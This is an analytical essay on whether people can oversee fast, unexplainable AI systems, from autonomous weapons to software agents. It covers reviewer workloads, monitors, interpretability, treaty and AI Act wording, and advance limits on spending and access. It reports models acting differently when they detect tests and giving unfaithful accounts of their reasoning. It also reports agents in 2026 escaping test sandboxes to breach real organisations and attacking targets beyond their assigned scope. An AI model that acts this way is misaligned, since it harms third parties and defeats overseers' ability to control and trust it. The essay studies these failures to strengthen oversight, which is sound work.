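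This describes fast operations more accurately than a claim that somebody approved every shot. The comparison between machines and subordinates is weaker, because mission command relies on trust and shared understanding. A lieutenant who finds a school where his orders say there is a barracks can see that the general wouldn't want him to attack it, and he can be court-martialed if he attacks anyway. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of the principles.

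A worse problem is that the standard may exclude nothing, because someone always switches the weapon on and any activation can easily be documented as an act of command. Hawley saw the same problem with an older requirement that air-defence systems be under "positive human control". Nobody clearly defined the term, and officials considered the requirement met by little more than "a warm body" at the console.

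Command is still a reasonable test if a commander can fail it. By Hawley's account, the officer commanding the Patriot batteries at Karbala gave an order without knowing which mode they were in, so he would have failed. A useful standard would require the commander to know what the system would treat as a target, how often it was wrong in similar conditions, and what new information would make her call off the operation. The standard should also apply to those who set the criteria, because otherwise no one would be in command of the most important decisions.

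### Two reviewers for every agent

For software agents, the difficulty is mostly one of numbers. Take a company with 50 agents, each of which takes four consequential actions a minute, such as changing a record or sending a payment. Together they take 200 actions a minute. If a person needs 30 seconds to review one, each minute of the agents' work creates 100 minutes of review:

50 agents × 4 actions a minute × 0.5 minutes = 100 reviewers

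The company would need two reviewers for every agent if the reviewers worked without a pause. If they can spend 80% of a shift reviewing, it needs 125 on duty at any time. Running the agents day and night means covering 168 hours a week, which takes 525 employees working 40-hour weeks. A single reviewer checking every action would have 0.3 seconds for each.

A review team that is too small falls further behind the longer the agents run. Suppose 50 agents take 200 actions a minute and ten reviewers can clear only 20. After an hour, 10,800 actions are waiting, which would take the team another nine hours to review. Somebody will then start approving them in batches. Buying another 50 agents may be cheap, but it doubles the number of reviewers needed.

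Nobody is likely to hire 525 people to watch 50 agents. The table compares other arrangements for the same company, with three minutes allowed per review when people see only selected actions.

| Arrangement | Reviewers busy at once | When a person sees a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 100 | Before it takes effect |
| Slow the agents to a tenth of their pace | 10 | Before it takes effect |
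| Review a random tenth | 60 | Afterwards, and nine times in ten never |
| Hold the 1% that nobody can undo | 6 | Before it takes effect, but only for that 1% |
| Halt the agents when they pass a limit | None until a halt | After the actions that caused the halt |
| Let a monitor flag suspicious actions | 7 | Before it takes effect, if the monitor flags it |

Slowing the agents is the simplest option, but it gives up nine-tenths of their output. The company could get the same result by running five agents at full speed. The company would also be under constant pressure to raise the limit, especially after a few weeks without incident.

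Reviewing only a sample of actions lets the machine keep its speed, but it does not prevent mistakes. It works for mistakes that repeat. If 1% of actions contain the same mistake, it will occur about ten times, over roughly five minutes, before one appears in the sample, and staff can then correct the other nine. Sampling does not protect against a single action that causes serious damage, such as deleting the customer database.

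Delaying irreversible actions focuses review on the actions where mistakes do the most harm. This requires knowing in advance which actions are irreversible, but a series of changes that each look harmless can add up to something nobody can undo. The delay also only helps if someone reviews the action before the delay ends. Work that depends on the delayed action has to wait, which could be harmful if an urgent repair is needed.

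American stock exchanges introduced automatic trading halts, known as "circuit breakers", after the crash of October 1987. Trading in all US shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except near the end of the day. At 20%, trading stops until the next day. Falling prices triggered these halts four times in March 2020. Much shorter halts can also help. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in one major contract for five seconds, after which its price stabilised and began to recover.

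A circuit breaker can stop everyone without identifying who is wrong, which gives people time to think and decide what happens next. But some losses occur before the halt, and honest trading stops too. A breaker also protects only against what it measures. In 2010 many individual shares kept falling after the futures had steadied. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes without triggering a market-wide halt, because the market as a whole barely moved. People may also rush to trade before the limit is reached. In January 2016 China suspended its new circuit breaker within days, after it seemed to encourage panic selling.

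An agent could be stopped automatically when it deletes too many records in an hour, spends too much money or errors suddenly rise. These triggers wouldn't prevent an agent from doing serious damage with a single action. Stopping an agent also isn't always safe, since it can leave a database half-updated.

In the last arrangement, software reads every action and people review what it flags. Suppose one action in 500 is harmful, the same rate as for the shop's developer in the previous section. The 50 agents then attempt 12,000 actions an hour, of which 24 are harmful. If the monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the rest, reviewers receive about 141 cases an hour. At three minutes each, that is enough work for seven people. About one flagged case in seven is harmful, which is often enough to keep reviewers attentive. The monitor misses two or three harmful actions an hour, and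 reviewers will wrongly approve some of the harmful actions it flags.

This sacrifices independence unless the company takes care to preserve it. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agents, or reads only the agents' account of their work, it may make the same mistakes, and its agreement will make everyone more confident. According to Central Command, this happened at Karbala, where a second battery seemed to confirm the first one's error. A good monitor needs other evidence, such as the bank's record of a payment or the state of the database.

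A company will usually do best to combine several checks. It can hold the few actions it can't undo until a person approves them, use a monitor to check the rest, have people review a sample of what the monitor passes, and set limits that stop the whole system when they are reached. The sampling is easy to neglect, but it is how the company would find out what the monitor misses.

### Who sets the deadline?

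All of this assumes that the agents have to be fast. In missile defence, the enemy's attack determines how quickly the system must respond, and some civilian systems also face deadlines that their operators don't choose. Equipment that protects a power grid has to cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second. Software that defends a network may have to block an intruder before anyone is awake.

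Much of the work that companies give to agents is different. The bank can hold its rejection letters for a day, and a supplier can usually wait until the afternoon for a payment. Companies have good reasons to want the speed, since it saves money and pleases customers, but they could choose to go slower.

Even in war, there is sometimes more time for review than it seems. The crew that mistook the Tornado for a missile had a minute to decide whether to fire. They would probably have seen the error if they had used more of that minute, though waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Strikes on fixed targets such as buildings can often wait another hour for checking, unless the enemy is about to move what is inside. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared the problem to deciding how fast to run with scissors, and told CNN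 that the present approach is to sprint.

A company may argue that it can't wait for human review because its rivals won't, just as armed forces argue about their adversaries. That pressure is real, but a regulator can order competing companies to slow down together, as a circuit breaker stops all traders at once. No authority can do that for two hostile armies. When a company says review would take too long, the regulator should therefore ask what harm an hour's delay would do, and to whom. If the only harm is that a competitor would get there first, the regulator can make the competitor wait too.

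## Can people oversee a system that no one can explain?

Extra time helps a reviewer only if she can use it to learn more about the decision. The bank could hold its rejection letters for a week and still not know why its recruiting agent ranked one applicant above another. The agent's developers might not know either, because they don't write the rules that a modern AI model follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model gives good answers, but it doesn't give the developers an explanation of how the model produces them.

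### Three kinds of understanding

Someone who says that nobody understands an AI system may mean that nobody knows its mechanism (how it turns an input into an output). They may instead mean that nobody can explain a single result, such as why the agent gave a particular applicant a low score, or that nobody can predict what the agent will do under given conditions, such as when half the CVs come from abroad.

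People often have one kind of understanding without the others. Doctors can predict what a dose of paracetamol will do, although scientists still disagree about how the drug works. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere but can't predict the weather on a given day next month. Crash investigators can often find the cause of an accident that nobody predicted.

For people to be responsible for what a system does, they must be able to predict its behavior beforehand and find out the reason for it afterwards. A person who can't predict what a system will do isn't really choosing its effects when she switches it on. If the system causes harm, investigators need to know why so they can fix the fault, and the person harmed needs to know why so they can object.

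Neither task strictly requires knowing the mechanism, but this knowledge helps people predict what will happen in untested conditions. Engineers can calculate what load a new bridge will carry before any lorry crosses it because they understand how steel behaves. Without this knowledge, the main evidence about a system's future behaviour is its past behaviour.

### What a commander has to foresee

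A fighter pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile doesn't need to know how its detector works, but she does need to know that it flies towards hot engines and that a flare or, with early models, the sun can draw it away. A soldier with a bomb-sniffing dog knows even less about how the dog detects bombs, since he can't inspect what it smells. He relies on its training record, his long experience of watching it and his ability to tell when it is too tired to work. Armies hold both people responsible for how they use the missile or the dog, and few people would call that unfair.

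IHL supports this view, because its rules on attacks largely concern effects. A speaker from Utrecht University argued, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that the duties to take precautions and assess proportionality presume that people can foresee what an attack will do. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position on non-legal grounds in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people could keep this ability without directly controlling AI systems.

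Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Explanation matters even when people can predict how often a weapon will fail. Suppose trials show that a weapon picks the right target 98 times in 100, but nobody knows what goes wrong the other two times. A commander can't tell from the overall error rate whether the errors are random or follow a pattern. If they are random, she can weigh them as she would weigh stray artillery shells. If the weapon always mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, she shouldn't use it anywhere near an ambulance.

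The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also defended the Geneva draft's ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, arguing that it puts the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Under the draft, people must be able to do both. A crew might anticipate that a swarm of drones will scatter over a town but have no way to limit the damage, while a crew that releases the same swarm over empty sea has limited the damage even if it can't predict where each drone will go.

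### Why the Geneva text lost four words

The longest argument about understanding in Geneva was over a requirement in an earlier rolling text. That text, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), called on states to ensure that the weapons' effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The chair's draft had dropped that language by January 2026, and Human Rights Watch asked him to restore it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants thought states had already agreed on much of it. Stop Killer Robots argued that nobody can adequately understand a system's effects without these four properties. The draft report of July 2026 restored the requirement.

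Delegates debated the wording again on 2 September. Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama wanted to keep the terms "predictable" and "reliable". Ukraine defended them as common sense, since any responsible user of a weapon would want it to be both. Australia, Japan and Singapore supported a French proposal to qualify them with "adequately" or "sufficiently", because no weapon is perfectly predictable. Singapore said the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the text would require.

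The British delegation objected that none of the terms "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" has a distinct legal meaning. It suggested dropping "traceable", which in technical use means that someone can reconstruct the data and logic behind an output. It thought "explainable" already covered most of this. The delegation wanted to tidy up the paragraph and didn't ask to remove it.

The next morning the chair kept the paragraph and added a clarification. According to a United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed under IHL or as having a shared interpretation. The report the experts adopted two nights later contained none of the four terms. Human Rights Watch doesn't say which states asked for this particular cut, and no public account appears to identify them.

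The United States is easy to suspect because of its position on the rest of the text, but that position is not proof. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) says American representatives would not accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

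The claim that these words are missing from international humanitarian law is the weaker of the two known objections. Proportionality makes little sense if nobody can foresee the harm, so the law already relies on predictability without naming it. Pakistan also argued in March that the test should be whether the safeguards meet this century's challenges, whatever words older treaties used.

The complaint about unclear meaning has more force. A weapon that works in 95% of trials might be reliable enough against a warship at sea but far too unreliable in a city. The word "adequately" allows for this difference but gives no standard for judging it. The speaker from Utrecht University proposed writing the substance into other paragraphs, and argued that the draft already covered most of it, for example in the rules on testing. The main gap was traceability, and an instruction for states to keep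 operational logs would have filled it. The final text doesn't mention traceability. This is probably the most serious loss, because investigators can retest a weapon after an accident but can't recover a record that nobody kept.

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the preparatory meeting a week later that one general requirement remained, that people must be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. He had changed an earlier wording on 3 September because, he said, it is difficult to ensure that anyone actually understands. A state could therefore satisfy the requirement by providing a clear manual, even if no one read it. Article 14 of the AI Act has a similar weakness.

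### What the AI Act requires people to explain

Article 13 of the AI Act, one of several that impose explanation duties, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system was in testing, which known or foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate and, when appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. Most of this information helps the deployer predict how the system will perform.

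Article 13 is less demanding about reasons. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could argue that its system has no such ability, so there is nothing to describe. Article 14(4) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available. That should prevent the provider from selling a system whose scores no recruiter can interpret, although it leaves open how well a recruiter must understand them.

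Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of a decision that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most kinds of listed high-risk system and applies when a deployer relies on the system's output for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank would have to tell a rejected applicant that the agent scored her application, what the recruiter did with the score and what counted against her.

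None of these articles requires anyone to explain how a model works inside. The closest requirement in the Act is that the technical documentation providers prepare for the authorities must describe the system's "general logic" and main design choices. "It is a neural network trained on past applications" describes a system's general logic without giving an applicant any useful information.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice took a practical approach to the same problem under the GDPR. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

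The bank can produce this kind of explanation without knowing the mechanism. It changes one fact in the application, runs the agent again and compares the scores. If adding a missing licence raises the applicant's score from 48 to 71, the bank can tell her something true and useful. The method can miss causes that only matter in combination, such as a foreign degree that lowers the score only if the applicant also has a gap in employment. It also costs money, because the bank has to run the agent several times for every change if the scores vary slightly from run to run.

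### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation may satisfy the law without improving the decision. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems, looked at their chest X-rays and judged the likely causes. On their own, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer.

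The researchers had also built biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in everybody aged 80 or over. Advice from biased models reduced accuracy by 11.3 points. With highlighting, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference could be due to chance. The biased models highlighted irrelevant areas of the image, but most clinicians didn't use this evidence to reject the advice. The study used written cases, so clinicians might be more careful with real patients, or more rushed.

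*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) describes a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some participants could see the model's whole formula, while others saw only its answers. Those who saw a simple formula were better at predicting the model's answers. But participants who could see the model's formula were worse at an important part of oversight, noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual flat. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause.

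Language models can produce fluent explanations of their answers, but these seem to make oversight harder. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

Explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes if they are easy to check. In five experiments, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked 731 people to solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. With difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI drew its proposed route, because following a drawn route is much quicker than finding one. When the explanation was hard to check, much of the benefit disappeared.

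These successes are too specific to show up in the average. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI and found no significant difference between those with explanations from the AI and those without.

An explanation is therefore useful to the bank if it points to something outside the agent. "No adviser's licence found" lets the recruiter open the CV and look for the licence. "Strong overall match, 83% confidence" gives her nothing to check and may make her more likely to agree with the agent. A regulator could reasonably ask the software firm for evidence that recruiters catch more errors with its explanations than without them, though the Act doesn't clearly require it.

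### What developers can see inside a frontier model

Interpretability researchers try to work out a model's mechanism from its internal activity. They look for patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas, such as a city or a rhyme, and alter them to see how the output changes. In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

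The model's explanation of its own reasoning was therefore plausible but wrong. The bank's agent could give a recruiter a similarly false explanation of a candidate's score, and she could not detect the error from the text alone.

Anthropic's researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases it captured only part of what the model was doing, and analyzing one short prompt could take hours. Methods have improved since, but models have also grown, and no developer claims it can explain everything a frontier model does. Interpretability can help investigators answer some specific questions about a model, but it can't yet give a regulator the kind of assurance that a structural calculation gives about a bridge.

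Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than internal activity. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested how complete this written reasoning is by including hints to the answer in multiple-choice questions. When a model had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the exact figures are little guide to current ones.

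A model's reasoning can leave things out and still be a good source of warnings. Developers use "monitorability" to mean how well someone can detect particular kinds of behaviour, such as cheating on a task, by reading a model's reasoning. A December 2025 OpenAI study found that monitoring the reasoning worked considerably better than monitoring actions and answers alone. But OpenAI has since said that monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship. This is credible because a company gains little by admitting it.

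The decline matters for any oversight plan that relies on people or software reading the agent's reasoning. The bank can't assume that the next version of its agent will be as easy to monitor as the last. It should ask the software firm to measure this again for each new model, and keep other evidence, such as logs of the agent's actions. It shouldn't present the written reasoning to a rejected applicant as the cause of the decision.

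### When a system recognises the test

People can test a system they can't explain, but this works only if the system behaves in the test as it will in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The test results were accurate for the laboratory, but in 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

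Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios are often tidy and slightly artificial. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Shown one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for human judges.

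There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though it doesn't necessarily do so. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training reduced this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it was less likely to misbehave when it mentioned this. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's 2026 safety framework now gives "evaluation awareness" as an example of a capability that could contribute to a loss of control.

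Interpretability may help here. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers suppressed internal activity in the model associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. Ordinary test scores had not revealed this, which is a reason to value even partial knowledge of how a model works.

Volkswagen's deception came to light after researchers drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. People can similarly check samples of an AI agent's real work. For job applications, this may catch errors soon enough if the letters are held for a day, but checking after the fact is much less acceptable for a weapon.

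### Is tested behaviour enough?

The case for relying on tests is strongest for a narrow system such as the Phalanx gun, which a navy can test against many kinds of target in different weather. If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. If a system passes 3,000 out of 3,000 such tests, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases.

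Even that may not be good enough for software agents. The 50 agents in the previous section took 12,000 actions an hour, so one failure in 1,000 would mean 12 failures an hour. More importantly, the rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. Suppose one action in 20 is unlike anything in the tests, and the agents fail on 10% of those. The overall failure rate is then

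0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

or about 71 failures an hour. Almost all of them come from the untested actions, so another 3,000 tests of the familiar kind would hardly change the estimate.

Trained animals can fail in the same way. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under enemy tanks. By most accounts, the dogs had practised with Soviet tanks, and in battle some ran towards Soviet tanks instead of enemy ones. Their trainers had good evidence of how the dogs behaved in training but too little evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

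General-purpose agents often face unfamiliar situations. During the shop experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude proposed delivering products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. Testers probably would not have thought to check for this behavior before deployment. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on an unstated assumption that people can draw a clear boundary around a system when they deploy it, and that its risks then stay fairly stable. If that assumption fails for general-purpose agents, the accuracy figures in an agent's instructions will be least informative for unfamiliar tasks, where the deployer most needs them.

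People who want strict limits on autonomous weapons reply that a system should be used only in the conditions its tests covered. This is why delegates in Geneva argued so hard over the wording on tests. The ICRC wanted testing in "realistic and variable" environments. The speaker from Utrecht University warned that without the word "variable", a state could test a weapon in a few settings unlike the ones where it would fight. Under this approach, people can still use a system they don't understand, but they have to test it further before using it more widely.

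The bank needs its agent only to assess applications, so it loses little by giving up a general-purpose agent's ability to handle things it hadn't planned for. Defining the tested conditions is harder. The bank can't describe everything that 600 strangers might write in a cover letter the way a navy can describe the speed and size of the objects its gun will meet. But it can decide which records the agent may open and whether the agent may send a letter without a recruiter's approval. When people can't anticipate what a system will encounter, they have to put more effort into limiting what it can do.

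## Can limits set in advance do the work of supervision?

A Harpy crew decides before launch where the weapon will circle and for how long. If this counts as human control, people could control software agents in much the same way, by setting an agent's limits beforehand instead of watching each step.

Several participants took roughly this view of weapons in the last week of the Geneva talks, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC said that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in each attack. Israel said people might exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout an operation, saying that an air-defence crew may have only seconds to act.

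However, facts change after launch, and IHL also requires people to call off an attack when they do. Limits can replace supervision only if they are tight enough that little is likely to change within them.

### What each limit does for a weapon

Setting limits in advance is an old idea in Geneva. In 2023 the GGE on LAWS said that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch. In its December 2025 draft, the group added the number of engagements and explained that all these limits are meant to ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects. The limits work differently for the Phalanx, which defends a ship, and the Harpy, which searches for targets.

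Limiting a weapon to certain types of target reduces what it can hit by mistake. The Phalanx fires at fast objects closing on the ship, and few civilian objects behave like that. The Harpy attacks radars, so its crew has to know which other transmitters in the area might resemble the intended target. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as a warship or an air-defence radar. A farmhouse with soldiers in it is also a lawful target, but only until they leave, and a weapon launched an hour earlier could still attack it after they have gone. The ICRC (2026) would ban weapons that target people directly. People are an extreme case of the same problem, because a soldier can surrender in a moment.

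Limits on duration and area keep the crew's information from becoming outdated or too thin. A Phalanx engagement lasts seconds and takes place close to the ship, where the crew can see most of what is flying, so the duration to limit is how long the sailors leave the gun in automatic mode. A Harpy may circle far beyond anything its crew can observe, and the risk of a mistaken attack then grows with both area and time. Suppose civilian signals that the weapon could mistake for its target appear at random, on average once every 25 hours in each 1,000 square kilometres. The chance that at least one appears is about 2% in one hour over 500 square kilometres, but about 70% in six hours over 5,000 square kilometres, even though the weapon is equally accurate in both cases.

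A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage if everything else goes wrong. Each Harpy destroys itself along with its target, so it can hit only one wrong target, but a crew that launches 18 of them could hit 18. The Phalanx can keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. Capping its engagements would limit the damage from a fault, but could also leave the ship undefended against the last missile of a salvo. The chair had dropped the phrase "number of engagements" from his proposed text by the final week. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore it, and the ICRC denied that the phrase merely repeated the reference to scale.

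These limits do little if the weapon can change them, so the December draft said that a system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the aim more strictly, as ensuring that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record on the last evening that it read the provision as allowing autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is easy to accept, because a Harpy that flies around a storm still has the same mission. But self-protection could get around the limit if it allowed a weapon to attack anything that threatened it.

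The last safeguard, timely deactivation, is for when people discover that they set the limits badly. A sailor can switch off the Phalanx, but a weapon that is out of contact needs its own mechanism, and the draft allowed for one that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself. A timer can trigger this even when the enemy is jamming the radio, though it involves no judgment.

None of the drafts set a maximum area or mission length. The ICRC considered this reasonable and argued that every measure is required, even though its details vary from case to case. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the preparatory meeting in September that the adopted report still specifies how people exercise control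 and judgment and includes measures for doing so. But the report is non-binding, and Washington had sought flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. A state could therefore set a limit of one month and an entire province and say that it had followed the text.

### The same limits for an agent

Each of these limits has a fairly close equivalent for software. The table gives examples for an agent that buys supplies for the online shop.

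| Limit on a weapon | Limit on an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Which accounts, files and people it may affect | Supplier accounts, but no customer records |
| Duration | How long its mandate and its passwords last | Eight hours, unless a manager renews them |
| Area | Which networks and systems it can reach | The ordering system and 15 approved suppliers |
| Number of engagements | How much it may spend, send or delete | 20 orders, 50 emails and no deletions |
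| No change of mission | No power to widen its own permissions, or to start other agents with wider ones | Only a manager can add a supplier |
| Deactivation | A way to cancel all its access at once | One switch that blocks its account and its payment card |

The area limit is the hardest to apply to AI agents. A crew can draw the Harpy's area on a map, but an agent with a single email account can reach anyone who reads its messages. An agent that lacks permission to delete files can still get one deleted by asking a warehouse employee to do it. The ICRC's distinction between what an object is and how people use it also applies, because a rule that lets an agent delete anything in the temporary files folder stops being safe once somebody saves a contract there.

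Unlike an agent, a weapon also gets some of its limits from physics. A Harpy runs out of fuel whether or not anyone planned for it. An agent can run for as long as someone pays for the computing, so people have to build every limit on it, and they may build some of them wrongly.

The shop can set such a limit by writing "never spend more than €500 on an order" in the agent's instructions, or by giving the agent a payment card that the bank will decline above €500. The instruction works only if the agent still takes account of it after hundreds of steps, interprets it as the shop intended and follows it. The card works even if the agent does none of this. A spending check in the shop's own software falls between the two, because an agent that can edit the software might remove the check while fixing something else.

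Nannini and colleagues treat restricting an agent's privileges outside the model as one of the main security problems for agents under the AI Act. They also say a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. Without one, the shop can't know whether it has limited everything that needs a limit.

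Instructions are still useful for things a card or filter can't check, such as whether an email is polite. For anything that could do serious damage, the shop should ask whether the limit would still hold if the agent had never received the instruction.

### What a purchasing agent can lose

Suppose the shop's agent normally places 12 orders a day averaging €150, or €1,800 in total. It can place one order a minute, and its account holds €400,000. The shop sets three limits: no order may exceed €500, the agent may place at most 20 orders in each eight-hour period, and its mandate ends after eight hours unless a manager renews it.

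To find the worst loss, assume that the agent starts buying worthless goods at nine on Friday morning, as fast as its limits allow, that nobody notices until nine on Monday, and that the shop can't return any of them.

| Limits in force | Calculation | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 20 × €500 | €10,000 |
| No cap per order | One order can empty the account | €400,000 |
| No cap on the number of orders | 480 × €500 | €240,000 |
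| No end to the mandate | 9 periods × €10,000 | €90,000 |
| Only the cap per order | €30,000 an hour for 13 hours and 20 minutes | €400,000 |
| None | One order can empty the account | €400,000 |

The cap per order does almost nothing by itself, since the agent can empty the account with 800 small orders by late Friday evening. The mandate helps because a manager has to look before the agent gets another 20 orders, but it does not reduce the loss in the first eight hours. A manager who renews it eight times without looking would lose the same €90,000 as a shop with no time limit.

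The three limits together still allow more than five times the agent's normal spending. Capping total spending at €3,000 per period would reduce the worst possible loss by 70% and rarely restrict normal spending. People tend to set a separate limit for each thing they can count. They should also multiply the limits together to see the total they allow.

The shop also has to count the full cost of each contract towards the cap. If the agent signs a three-year contract at €500 a month, a cap applied only to the first payment will allow it, and 20 such contracts would cost €360,000. No spending cap limits the damage when the agent fails to place an order and, for example, packaging runs out in the week before Christmas.

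Even so, the caps make supervision much easier. Because they limit the worst loss to €10,000, a manager can read the day's orders in the evening and cancel the bad ones, instead of having to check each order before it goes out.

### Limits that failed in 2026

Four episodes in 2026 tested whether such limits hold for very capable agents. Most began in tests or training, where the developer controls the conditions and has strong reasons to contain the agents.

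In July, OpenAI ran a test of its agents' hacking skills that assumed each agent would stay inside the test and work in isolation. Both limits failed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. If so, they were still pursuing something close to their assigned goal, by means nobody had authorised.

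The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The ability to stop the agents was therefore no safeguard during the attack, because the people who could have stopped them didn't know they needed to. In August OpenAI paused work on its next model wherever that work didn't meet strengthened controls, announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

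At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations in tests dating back to April. Anthropic had assumed the tests were limited to test systems, but it had misconfigured them. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

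The OpenAI lapse on 20 September was smaller. An agent in training contacted an outside chatbot, although a filter was supposed to restrict its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. The Press Trust of India reported that this lapse triggered the pause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

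The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked at a different kind of limit, the scope of an assigned task. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assigned scope, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks stayed inside the simulation, but the task's scope did not prevent them. If runs are independent, ten runs would include at least one such attack about 97% of the time at Astra's rate and 48% at Sol's.

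OpenAI had restricted Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers before the institute published its findings on 28 September. The restriction limits who can use those abilities but doesn't make the model better at staying within its task. Also on 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

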